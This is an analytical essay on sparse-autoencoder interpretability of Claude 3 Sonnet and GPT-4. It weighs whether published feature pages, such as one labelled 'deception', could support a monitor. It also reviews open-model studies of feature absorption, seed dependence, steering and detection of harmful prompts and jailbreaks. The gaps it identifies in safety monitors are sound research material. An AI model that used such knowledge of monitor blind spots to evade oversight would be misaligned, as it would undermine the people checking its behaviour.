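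Aaron Scher raised a different doubt in a comment on *EIS XIII* (2024), the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper's critique of the paper. Scher had hoped that Sonnet's feature for AI systems that threaten humanity would fire strongly on texts about AI risk and weakly on loosely related ones. But some of its weakest firings were on texts directly about AI risk, including one about machines programmed to destroy all technology except their own. He said he had picked this example himself.

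Scher concluded that the feature's recall was probably poor and that a monitor based on it would have to count every activation above zero. That would include the weak activations, which had the lowest precision in Anthropic's tests. His example is good evidence that a higher cut-off would miss relevant texts, but weaker evidence about recall at a cut-off of zero, because the feature did activate on every text he could see.

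Readers could also have judged the dictionaries as a whole. Anthropic's online catalogue included 1,000 randomly selected features from each of the three dictionaries, according to a comment on Mowshowitz's *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024), though another reader remembered finding only a job advertisement there shortly after the release. If someone had checked all 1,000 features from one dictionary and found a clear pattern in 70% of them, the margin of error would have been about three percentage points. The paper itself used only 100 random features in its automated tests and 50 in a check by hand. Nobody appears to have published a count for the full 1,000.

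### What 20 examples can show about precision

Suppose the page for a feature labeled "deception" shows 20 passages drawn at random from one band of activation strength, and a reader finds deception in all 20. If the feature's precision in that band is p, the chance of this result is p²⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.861, and smaller when p is lower. So the reader can say with 95% confidence that the feature's precision in that band is above 86%.

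A single passage without deception would lower this bound to about 78%. The bound also applies to only one band. If the page had ten bands and all 200 passages fitted the label, a reader who wanted to be 95% confident about all ten bands at once could claim only that precision is above 77% in each. Readers have only five random passages for each of the six features in the later version of OpenAI's paper. If all five fitted the label, they would show only that the precision is above 55%.

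The calculation is valid only if whoever chose the label had not yet seen the 20 passages. A label written to describe those passages will fit them. Anthropic published its labels with the pages, but Claude or the team presumably wrote them after reading examples, possibly the same 20.

The 20 strongest firings do not support such a bound, because they are not a random sample. For example, Gao and colleagues found a GPT-2 feature that is active on about 20% of tokens. Its strongest firings are mostly on repetitive text, such as lists of dates, chapter numbers and chess moves, but its randomly sampled firings usually looked unrelated to one another. It would look like a clean feature for repetition on a page that showed only the strongest examples.

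Anthropic's random samples avoid this problem, but precision on public texts may still be a poor guide to precision in conversations with a chatbot. Suppose the deception feature fires on 90% of passages with deception and on 0.1% of the rest. Its precision is about 90% if 1% of the public passages contain deception, but the same feature's precision is only about 8% if one chatbot reply in 10,000 does.

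### Why the pages cannot support a monitor

A monitor also needs high recall, and the pages give almost no information about that. Suppose the public texts contain 10,000 passages with deception. The feature might fire on 3,000 of them (30% recall) or on 9,900 (99% recall). The page could show the same examples in both cases, since there are thousands of firings to choose from either way. But a monitor would miss 7,000 passages in the first case and only 100 in the second.

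The coloured text gives a little evidence of what a feature misses. If a passage describes two lies and the feature fires on only one, the reader can see the miss. But a passage appears on the page only if the feature fires somewhere in it, so the reader never sees passages that the feature missed completely.

A researcher with the model and the encoder could measure the feature's recall on passages that people had marked as deceptive. If the feature fired on all 299 passages in a random sample, the researcher could be 95% confident that its recall was above 99%. Marking the passages would take some care, because deception is harder to define than the concepts in some of Anthropic's earlier tests, such as Arabic script and DNA sequences, which software can recognise from the tokens. But with only 299 passages to mark, the researcher could probably finish the test in a few days.

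Even this would measure recall only for deception in ordinary writing, because Anthropic's example texts contain no conversations in Claude's chat format. A company that wants to monitor Claude needs to detect replies in which Claude itself misleads a user, and a feature that fires reliably on novels about con men could fail to fire on those replies.

### The "don't stop" illusion

A label can fit every example on a page and still be too broad. OpenAI researchers found this in 2023 with a feature that fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop". Their automated test gave the label "stop" a high score because it mostly checked whether the label covered the cases where the feature fired, and gave much less weight to whether the feature stayed inactive on other uses of the word.

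A feature page has the same weakness, because every example would contain "stop". A reader might notice that each example also contains a negation and suggest a narrower label, but could not check whether the feature also fires on "never stop" or "refused to stop".

Gao and colleagues write that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific. If so, it should affect GPT-4's dictionary of 16 million features more than the small dictionaries for GPT-2. They wanted to measure how often labels were too broad, but using GPT-4 as the judge was extremely expensive, so they used a cheaper method called Neuron to Graph, which describes a feature as a set of short word patterns.

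The method starts with up to 16 passages on which the feature fires. For each one, it finds the shortest stretch of text, ending at the firing, that still activates the feature at least half as strongly. It then replaces the tokens in that stretch with padding to see which ones matter, and turns the others into wildcards to form a pattern. It uses another 16 firings to test how much of the feature's activity the patterns cover.

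OpenAI's paper reports results for two GPT-2 features. One fires on texts about pranks and puns. It fired at 97% of the places that matched its patterns, but the patterns covered only 56% of its firings. The other fires mostly on numbers inside dates and codes. It fired at just 6% of the matching places, and its patterns covered 5% of its firings. Gao and colleagues call the first percentage for each feature precision and the second recall. Treating the feature as the detector swaps the two terms, so the prank feature has a recall of 97% and a precision of 56%.

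The number feature's scores do not prove that it is meaningless, because the method can express only very simple patterns and the feature may respond to something that takes a whole sentence to recognise. The prank feature is a more useful warning, because a reader who saw only the firings that matched its patterns could not have known that they made up little more than half of the total.

The team also tried a stricter test on GPT-2. They replaced the real feature activations with those the patterns predicted, then measured how well the rest of the model predicted text. The result was better than they could get by explaining only pairs of neighbouring tokens. This kind of test shows how much of the model's performance remains when researchers keep only what they can explain, but running it requires the model and the whole dictionary.

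### Experiments that needed the model

By writing new text, Anthropic could learn much more about Sonnet's addition feature than outsiders could from the published pages. Templeton and colleagues found that the feature fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fired on a function called "bar" when the code defined it as adding two numbers or as calling another function that did, but not when the code defined it as multiplying them. The team then clamped the feature to five times its maximum while Sonnet worked out what a multiplication function would return for 1 and 2. Sonnet answered 3 instead of 2, and its output described the function as returning the sum.

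The paper includes these tests, so readers can judge them. But without the model and the encoder, readers cannot run obvious further tests, such as trying a function that adds by counting up one step at a time, or a function called "add" that multiplies. They have to accept Anthropic's results and its choice of tests.

Comparing the two labs' features has the same limits. OpenAI's example feature for things being flawed covers flawed software, and Anthropic's code error feature covers mistakes in programs. Both are clearly about faults, but nobody outside the labs could check whether the GPT-4 feature fires on a misspelled variable or the Sonnet feature fires on a warped church. The activation strengths aren't comparable either, because the labs scaled the models' vectors differently before training the dictionaries and recorded them at different depths.

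Outsiders had one brief chance to see a feature's effects for themselves, when Golden Gate Claude was online. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* quotes a user who thought the steering was too strong because the model misread questions. *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, a post from a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a test in which its author presented some of the model's replies, including some from social media, to Claude 3 Opus as an interview with a dementia patient.

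Opus reported false memories, constant returns to the bridge, and wrong words that were close in meaning to the right ones. It described the patient's grammar and fluency as intact and suggested two forms of dementia. These observations fairly describe how the steered model wrote. But the author had picked the replies by hand and told Opus that the patient had dementia, so the diagnosis is not evidence of what the clamp did inside Sonnet.

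Tracing a circuit, a chain of features that affect one another, would have required more dictionaries than either lab had made for its large model. Both had published features from a single layer. For GPT-2, OpenAI released dictionaries for every layer, and Gao and colleagues point to several features that might belong to interesting circuits. One fires when an unexpected token interrupts a repeated sequence. It makes the model more likely either to interrupt the sequence again or to resume it where it broke off. To do similar work on GPT-4, outsiders would have needed the model itself and would have had to train dictionaries for its other layers.

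Without access to the model, outsiders also could not train a second dictionary on the same layer to see whether the same features appeared. The method was easier to check than the features. Anthropic's interpretability team repeated some of OpenAI's comparisons and confirmed that dictionaries using the TopK rule performed significantly better than standard ones.

### Stephen Casper's test for the Sonnet paper

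Some outsiders asked whether the Sonnet paper had shown anything useful. On 5 May 2024, Casper published ten predictions, each with a probability, about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. He checked them on 21 May, the day the Sonnet paper came out.

| Prediction | Probability | In the paper? |
|---|---|---|
| People judge whether the texts that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | Yes |
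| Researchers choose features that look interpretable and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the dictionary that beats existing low-cost methods | 20% | No |
| A model that loses unforeseen harmful abilities when it runs through the dictionary | 20% | No |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that appears in the dictionary's training data | 25% | No |
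| Finding and fixing a fault that does not appear in that data | 5% | No |
| Detecting unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks, from their high reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Training the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits that the researchers did not choose to suit the features | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p points for each thing it did not do, where p was the probability he had assigned to that thing. The paper gained 0.26 points for the three things it did and lost 1.00 for the seven it did not, for a total of −0.74. His probabilities add up to 3.74, so he expected it to do between three and four of the ten, and it did three. The shortfall is small, and a lab that had achieved one of the other seven might well have published it separately.

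Casper objected more strongly to which three the paper included. Earlier interpretability research had already done all of them, and none required features to beat another method. When another user asked why the steering examples did not count as a practical task, he replied that the experiments were "under a streetlight", meaning that the researchers had looked where success was easy. He wanted them to list the changes they would make to a model before trying to make them with features. He also wanted comparisons with fine-tuning and other ways of changing a model, though he acknowledged that a fair comparison would be difficult because a dictionary takes so much computing power to train.

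Casper also criticised the paper for leaving out earlier work on interpretability illusions, which he thought its methods were prone to. He wrote that peer review would normally catch such problems, but that Anthropic does not take part in it. He praised the paper's "brilliant experiments", but had begun to wonder whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did.

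All seven missing results would have required both the model and the dictionary, so outsiders could not have produced them for Sonnet. Chris Leong wrote in Anthropic's defence that independent researchers could run some of these experiments themselves but could not test whether the method scales. This is a good reason for Anthropic to have tested scaling first, but it also left Anthropic as the only organisation that could show whether Sonnet's features were useful.

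### What other researchers thought

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thought the work was useful but that other people systematically overrated this kind of research. He especially doubted that listing a model's features would reveal whether it was secretly deceptive. He thought that would probably take much harder technology and much more precise results. The deception example supports him, because readers who can't tell from a page whether recall is 30% or 99% can learn very little from it about whether a model is safe.

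Scher thought the main flaws were the lack of benchmarks and comparisons with other methods. He suggested testing whether clamping the sycophancy features changed Sonnet's score on a sycophancy benchmark. Anthropic's steering study that October did use benchmarks, but they measured social bias and general ability.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought that critics and enthusiasts were partly arguing about different things. He saw the paper as an attempt to understand sparse autoencoders and show that they scale, while much of the excitement came from people who had never seen a steered model. He believed Sonnet was the largest model he had seen anyone steer, but called this "a difference in degree not kind".

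Mowshowitz called Casper's critique a useful corrective but said it held Anthropic to an unreasonable standard. He wrote that Casper was asking whether the method beat the alternatives, while Anthropic was asking whether it worked at all and what it could do. Mowshowitz also agreed with John Pressman that a dictionary has value beyond steering. Researchers have to choose a concept themselves to steer with an ordinary vector, but a dictionary can turn up concepts they had not thought to look for.

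Casper, Nanda and another commenter, Cody Rushing, also disagreed about who was to blame for exaggerated claims. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK's House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Casper thought that how Anthropic presented its research had contributed to this. Nanda and Rushing blamed Andreessen Horowitz instead. Casper accepted that their points were "basically fair", but still thought that broad claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" added to the misunderstanding.

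A year later, there was still no sign that anyone had met most of Casper's standard. Traders in a Manifold prediction market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, in a model about as good as Claude Sonnet or better. The market resolved to "no". This is weak evidence, because only 18 people traded and the market's creator presumed the answer was no, then gave others a short time to argue otherwise.

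### The labs' replies and caveats

Mowshowitz thought some of the examples in the Sonnet paper looked hand-picked, but one of the paper's authors privately assured him that they were not. He also took the 3,000 random features as evidence that the findings were more robust than they looked.

Readers can use the random features to check whether a typical feature has a clear pattern, which addresses one part of the charge. The random features don't help readers judge the steering results, because a feature page cannot show how many features the team tried to steer with before it found the ones in the paper, or how often those features failed on other prompts.

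Anthropic acknowledged the larger problem in the abstract of its paper, where Templeton and colleagues write that they "lack rigorous methods" for telling whether the features faithfully capture what the model computes. OpenAI said something similar about its own interpretations. In August 2024, three Anthropic researchers returned to the question of how to evaluate features. Their work appeared in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal notes that the team asked readers to treat like preliminary results from a colleague at a lab meeting.

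These caveats make the papers more trustworthy, but they do not replace outside tests. Readers can learn that recall is unmeasured and that some features are unclear, yet they still cannot find out whether a particular feature, such as the one for deception, has a serious problem.

### What the dictionary alone would have added

If the labs had published their dictionaries but kept the models private, no "No" in the table would have changed, but outsiders could have looked for faults in the dictionaries themselves. In GPT-2, Gao and colleagues often found that two of the ten most active features had almost exactly opposite decoder directions. The less active of the two always seemed uninterpretable. They suspect that training had gone wrong and that one feature canceled unwanted firings of the other. Anyone with the decoder weights could have searched the Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries for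 similar pairs.

The encoder weights can also show how a model organises its features. When the OpenAI team sorted GPT-2's features by their encoder weights, they found two loosely separated groups. About a quarter of the features mostly used one quarter of the residual stream's dimensions, and the rest mostly used the other three quarters. The team could not explain the difference from the weights, so they looked at which tokens activated the features. Features in the smaller group each fired on fewer than 100 different tokens, while some in the larger group fired on up to 1,000.

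With GPT-4's encoder weights, outsiders could have looked for similar groups of features and then used the viewer to interpret them. The viewer covered only 65,536 features, but that would have been enough to compare two large groups. Outsiders could have counted the different tokens on which each feature fired in its example texts, without running GPT-4.

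## What tests on open dictionaries found

Researchers who could not run Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4 tested the same method on models with public weights. Some used OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries or Gemma Scope, a large collection of dictionaries that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models in August 2024, and others trained their own. Access to the weights let them measure recall, repeat the training and compare steering with simpler methods, and most of the results were discouraging.

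### Features that skip some cases

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured recall, which the Sonnet paper had left out. They chose the first letter of a word as their concept because it has a clear right answer. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the vectors of Gemma 2 2B. A linear probe is a single direction, learned from labelled examples, that separates vectors with a concept from vectors without it. They then found the dictionary feature whose encoder direction was closest to each probe, and compared the feature with the probe on new words.

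No dictionary did as well as the probes. In a dictionary with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 looked like a clean detector of words that start with S. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

The decoder direction of feature 1085 points slightly towards "starts with S". Its cosine similarity with the S probe was 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But on "short" it fired about five times as strongly as feature 6510 did on other S words, so it added about as much of the S direction to the stream. Zeroing feature 1085 weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short" far more than zeroing any other feature did. When the team first removed the S component from its direction, zeroing it had no significant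 effect.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and it results from the training objective. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" are two directions of length 1 at right angles. Two features that each fire at 1 can represent the word, which adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions can produce the same vector by firing at √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, so training favours the merged feature, and the S feature stops firing on "short". A TopK dictionary has no such penalty, but merging still helps because it frees one of the k places.

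The team found absorption in every one of the hundreds of dictionaries they tested, including some of their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in dictionaries with more features and in those with fewer features active on each token. They think they undercounted it because they left out cases in which several narrow features together replace the main feature, or the main feature fires only weakly. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing dictionaries, added a measure that includes these partial cases.

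Absorption is a worse problem than a label that is too broad, because nobody would guess a concept like "starts with S, except *short*". A deception feature could fire on most lies but not on lies about money, which would activate a narrower feature instead, and the deception feature's page would show no sign of the gap. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, the only one Anthropic checked for recall, was an easy case because a single landmark has few narrower concepts beneath it.

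### One model, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed, the number a program uses to generate the random numbers that training starts from.

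An algorithm then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. The researchers counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder directions and pairing by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features met this test. Among nine dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,072 features, shared 30% of them.

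Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict fairly accurately from that description which texts activated it. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A researcher who had used only the second seed would probably never have seen the citation feature.

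This makes feature counts harder to interpret. Both labs' estimates of how many features a full map would need make the most sense if the model has a fixed set of features. If many features depend on the seed, part of the count describes the dictionary's training run instead of the model.

GPT-4's dictionary may share fewer features with a retrained copy than Sonnet's would. In tests, TopK dictionaries, the type OpenAI used, overlapped less than ReLU dictionaries with a penalty like Anthropic's. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found overlaps above 90% with smaller ReLU dictionaries. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew, which is a concern for both labs, and rose with longer training, which OpenAI could not complete.

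Later work makes the problem look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. Features that usually reappeared accounted for most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct the vectors and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

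Gerasimov and colleagues also found that different runs can cover the same part of the space with different features. For example, one run might produce the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might produce (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). Any vector in three dimensions can be described with either set. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so none would count as shared under the 0.7 rule.

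If this account is right, a second run on Sonnet would probably recover the features that matter most to the model's predictions, but it might miss a rare feature that matters only for safety.

### Readable features from models that had learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers, and trained dictionaries on the randomized models. A language model described 100 features from each dictionary, then used each description to judge whether the feature had fired on highlighted tokens.

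In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the descriptions scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained one. Scores fell close to chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the judge wasn't approving everything.

A random network can still process the same word similarly each time, so a dictionary can learn a feature for that word. Features from the random models did tend to fire on only one or a few different tokens, even in the deeper layers, while features from the trained models became less tied to single tokens with depth.

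Anthropic's comparison of randomly chosen Sonnet features and neurons is good evidence that features are easier to describe than neurons. It is weaker evidence that features capture what Sonnet learned, because Anthropic did not report scores for a randomised Sonnet. Anthropic ran a similar control on its one-layer model in 2023, and the trained model clearly did better than the randomised one. Heap and colleagues also found a gap between the trained and randomised versions of the smallest Pythia model, but the gap was smaller in larger models.

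The evidence is much stronger for the Sonnet features that Anthropic studied individually. For example, a detector of single tokens could not have passed the tests of the code error feature.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted the dictionary instead. In one version, each decoder direction had to stay at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, this dictionary scored 0.87 for how well descriptions predicted its features, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary dictionary. It scored 0.69 at recognising concepts, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary one, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 at changing one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others.

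These numbers are less damaging than they sound, because a limit of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction within that limit can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to its starting point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the team fixed the directions completely, the dictionaries explained much less of the variance (0.58 instead of 0.85 in one comparison) and were worse at editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and that seems right.

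I find their experiment with artificial data more worrying. They made vectors with 100 entries from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. TopK, the type OpenAI chose, did best with 43%, so it looks better here than in the comparison of seeds. The experiment did not include Anthropic's older type. But the Sonnet paper also reports how much of the variance its dictionaries explained, and this experiment shows that explained variance is a poor measure of whether the features are the right ones.

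### Steering compared with a prompt

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of steering methods. Its 500 concepts come from the labels of Gemma Scope features. In the first test, each method had to make Gemma 2 2B and 9B work each concept into answers to ordinary instructions, and a language model graded the answers as in the Eiffel Tower experiment. In the second test, each method had to tell texts with the concept from texts without it. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

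| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average vectors | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

The third row shows the simpler method, which Anthropic had tried on Sonnet with only one or two texts containing each concept. Wu and colleagues used 72 texts with each concept and 72 without, and the simpler method beat feature steering in 58.7% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. Anthropic was therefore right to caution that more texts might help, and its seven hand-picked cases are poor evidence that features steer better than the simpler method.

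Bad labels explain much of the poor detection. Choosing the feature from examples instead of labels raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, but a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Choosing features this way also didn't improve steering. Bad labels are a problem for anyone who relies on feature pages, where the label is often the only way to search.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to dictionaries. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users add tags such as "baseball", and looked for Gemma 2 9B features that fired often on posts with a given tag and rarely on others. From the features that also had a strong effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches. They clamped these features the way Anthropic had and scored close to LoRA on AxBench, though prompting still scored higher.

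The dictionaries contain some good steering features that the automatic labels had failed to identify. But a test of the best matches gives little evidence about a typical feature. The method also needs texts that people have already labelled, which removes one of the main advantages of a dictionary.

### Detecting harmful requests

Both labs hoped to use features for monitoring. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features of Gemma 2 9B could detect harmful intent in a user's prompt. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen. Some harmless prompts quoted a dangerous request but asked only for something like rewriting it in capital letters, so looking for alarming words wasn't enough.

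A linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, measured on the same scale as the detection scores in AxBench. The best single feature could not fit the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. The team had expected features to do well on the new prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

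Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the dictionary had lost information. Even a probe trained on the dictionary's full reconstruction scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original vectors.

The features did help the team find a mistake in the data. One of the best features for separating the two groups seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also reveal such problems. Like the DeepMind team, they saw few cases in which features beat ordinary probes.

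The team behind Gemma Scope, which included Smith and colleagues, made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) later described a wider move away from trying to reverse engineer models completely and towards work that the team could test on concrete safety tasks.

Smith and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, found features slightly better than probes at detecting misuse related to biology when using their own models. The Anthropic team used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread over many tokens. The DeepMind team tried this too and gained little, perhaps because Gemma's activations at the end of the user's message already contained the information about harmful intent.

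### Using dictionaries to find the unexpected

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the DeepMind test was weak evidence about dictionaries. He thought that even a perfect dictionary might not beat a probe, because the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggested the dictionary had failed to find the right concept.

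The DeepMind researcher thought most of the good uses of dictionaries were in discovery and generating hypotheses, where Mowshowitz and Pressman had also seen value beyond steering. Others in the discussion compared dictionaries to clustering, which sorts data into groups that are often useful but aren't the only correct ones. That comparison fits the results on seeds well.

Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unexpected problems. He saw more value in correcting a known problem when nobody has the data to isolate it. In one of his examples, a classifier wrongly relied on gender, and researchers could switch off the features they recognised as gender-related without collecting texts labelled by gender. He acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words had also worked well, which made the example less impressive.

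The best argument for publishing the feature pages of closed models is that someone browsing random Sonnet features could notice a concept that Anthropic had missed, even without high recall or a perfect label. But this would only give them a hypothesis about Sonnet, and they would still need Anthropic to test it.

### What outsiders would have needed to run the tests

Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI could have run any of these tests in full on Sonnet or GPT-4.

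| Test | What it required | What outsiders could do with the public releases |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Model and whole dictionary | Look for gaps within the example texts |
| Different seeds | Two dictionaries for the same layer, and the model to train them | Nothing |
| Randomised model | The model's architecture, and a new dictionary for the random copy | Count the different tokens on which a feature fires |
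| Restricted dictionary | Model, and a second dictionary | Nothing |
| Steering against prompting | Model, and each feature's encoder and decoder weights | Compare Golden Gate Claude with a prompted Sonnet, for one day |
| Harmful intent | The model's vectors and the encoder | Nothing |

Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responded to in its strongest examples. Anthropic's pages coloured those tokens, so outsiders could have made the same measurement on the 1,000 random features from each Sonnet dictionary. They could have estimated how many features only detected a single word, but they could not have compared the result with a randomised Sonnet.

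Outsiders could have run some other checks with the dictionaries alone. Comparing two dictionaries takes only their weights, so if a lab had published dictionaries from two training runs, outsiders could have measured how much the features depend on the random seed. Chanin and colleagues also suggest that absorption may leave a mismatch between a feature's encoder and decoder directions. Anyone with the encoder and decoder weights could look for this mismatch, though it can have other causes.

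### How far the results apply to Sonnet and GPT-4

Absorption very probably affects both closed dictionaries. It results from training for sparsity, which both labs did, and it appeared in tests on three families of models and with both labs' types of autoencoder. Its rate in Sonnet or GPT-4 is much harder to guess, because the rate in those tests varied with the number of features and with how many were active on each token.

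Similarities between models give some further support. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that dictionaries for two different one-layer models had mostly similar features. But comparisons are difficult because even two dictionaries for the same model can share fewer than half their features. Starting dictionaries from the same random seed can also exaggerate their similarity. One study found good matches between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, but Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed. Even if Sonnet and Gemma both have a feature for deception, Sonnet's could have much better recall.

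The open dictionaries differ from the closed ones most in scale. Anthropic's largest dictionary has 256 times as many features as the Llama 3 8B dictionaries in the seed study, and GPT-4's has about 128 times as many. Most of the measured trends suggest that problems grow with size. Absorption rose and overlap between seeds fell as dictionaries grew, and random models became harder to tell from trained ones as the models grew. In AxBench, the average score for prompting rose from about 0.71 in the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 in the 9-billion-parameter one, while the score for feature steering stayed below 0.2 in both. Extending these trends to Sonnet is a guess, since none of the studies used a model close to its likely size.

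The result on harmful intent is the least certain to carry over. A dictionary with 34 million features could include a concept that a much smaller one lacks, and Anthropic's test on biology gives some reason for optimism. But Anthropic trained the Sonnet dictionaries without any chat conversations, and adding them helped most in the DeepMind test, so the published Sonnet features probably have the same weakness.

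Outsiders therefore do not know the recall of any safety feature in either closed dictionary, how many features would reappear if the dictionary were retrained with another seed, or whether typical features would steer better than a simple prompt. The labs may have measured some of this privately, and they could publish the answers without releasing any weights. For example, Anthropic could retrain its smallest Sonnet dictionary with a new seed and report the percentage of features that reappeared, without revealing anything about the model's width.

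## Later studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly kept to the 2024 pattern in their later studies. They showed more of what happens inside newer closed models, and outsiders got open models or tools on which to try similar methods. But neither company appears to have published the weights needed to repeat the main measurements on the closed models.

| Closed model | What readers could see | What the company kept | What outsiders could run instead |
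|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (March 2025) | Interactive graphs of features affecting one another on chosen prompts | The model and the network that supplies the features | Graph-making tools for open models |
| GPT-4o (June 2025) | Labels, example texts and steering results for ten features | The model and a dictionary of 2.1 million features | Open models that other researchers had trained to misbehave in the same way |
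| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 (July 2026) | Words read from the models' internal vectors | The models and the matrices that produce the words | Code, and a hosted demonstration on open models |

Neither company appears to have given a reason for withholding these weights when it announced the work.

### Tracing one answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

The feature pages of 2024 showed features one at a time. In March 2025, Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model it had released in October 2024. These graphs show how features influence one another as the model produces its next token.

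*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) begins with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether Haiku first works out "Texas" or has memorised a similar sentence.

Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku required features from every layer. The method, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail, uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Its encoder also reads the residual stream and activates a few features, but its decoder predicts the output of the model's neurons instead of rebuilding the vector that the encoder read. Each feature can contribute to the neuron outputs of its own layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features across all layers.

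The team runs the prompt and makes a node for each feature that fires. The prompt's tokens and the possible next tokens are nodes too, and so are the errors, meaning whatever part of the neurons' output the transcoder missed. The team also freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. With those fixed, the direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is a single number:

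edge(s → t) = a_s × Σ_ℓ W_dec,s(ℓ) · J_ℓ W_enc,t

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature, W_dec,s(ℓ) is the vector that feature adds at layer ℓ, and W_enc,t is the target feature's encoder vector. The Jacobian matrix J_ℓ describes how a small change at one point in the model affects another. The sum covers every layer between the two features.

A target feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature fires only if that sum passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Texas feature has a threshold of 3 and receives 4 from a Dallas feature, 1.5 from a feature for states and 0.5 from an error node. The sum is 6, so the Texas feature fires with an activation of 6. Without the Dallas feature, the sum would be 2 and the Texas feature would not fire.

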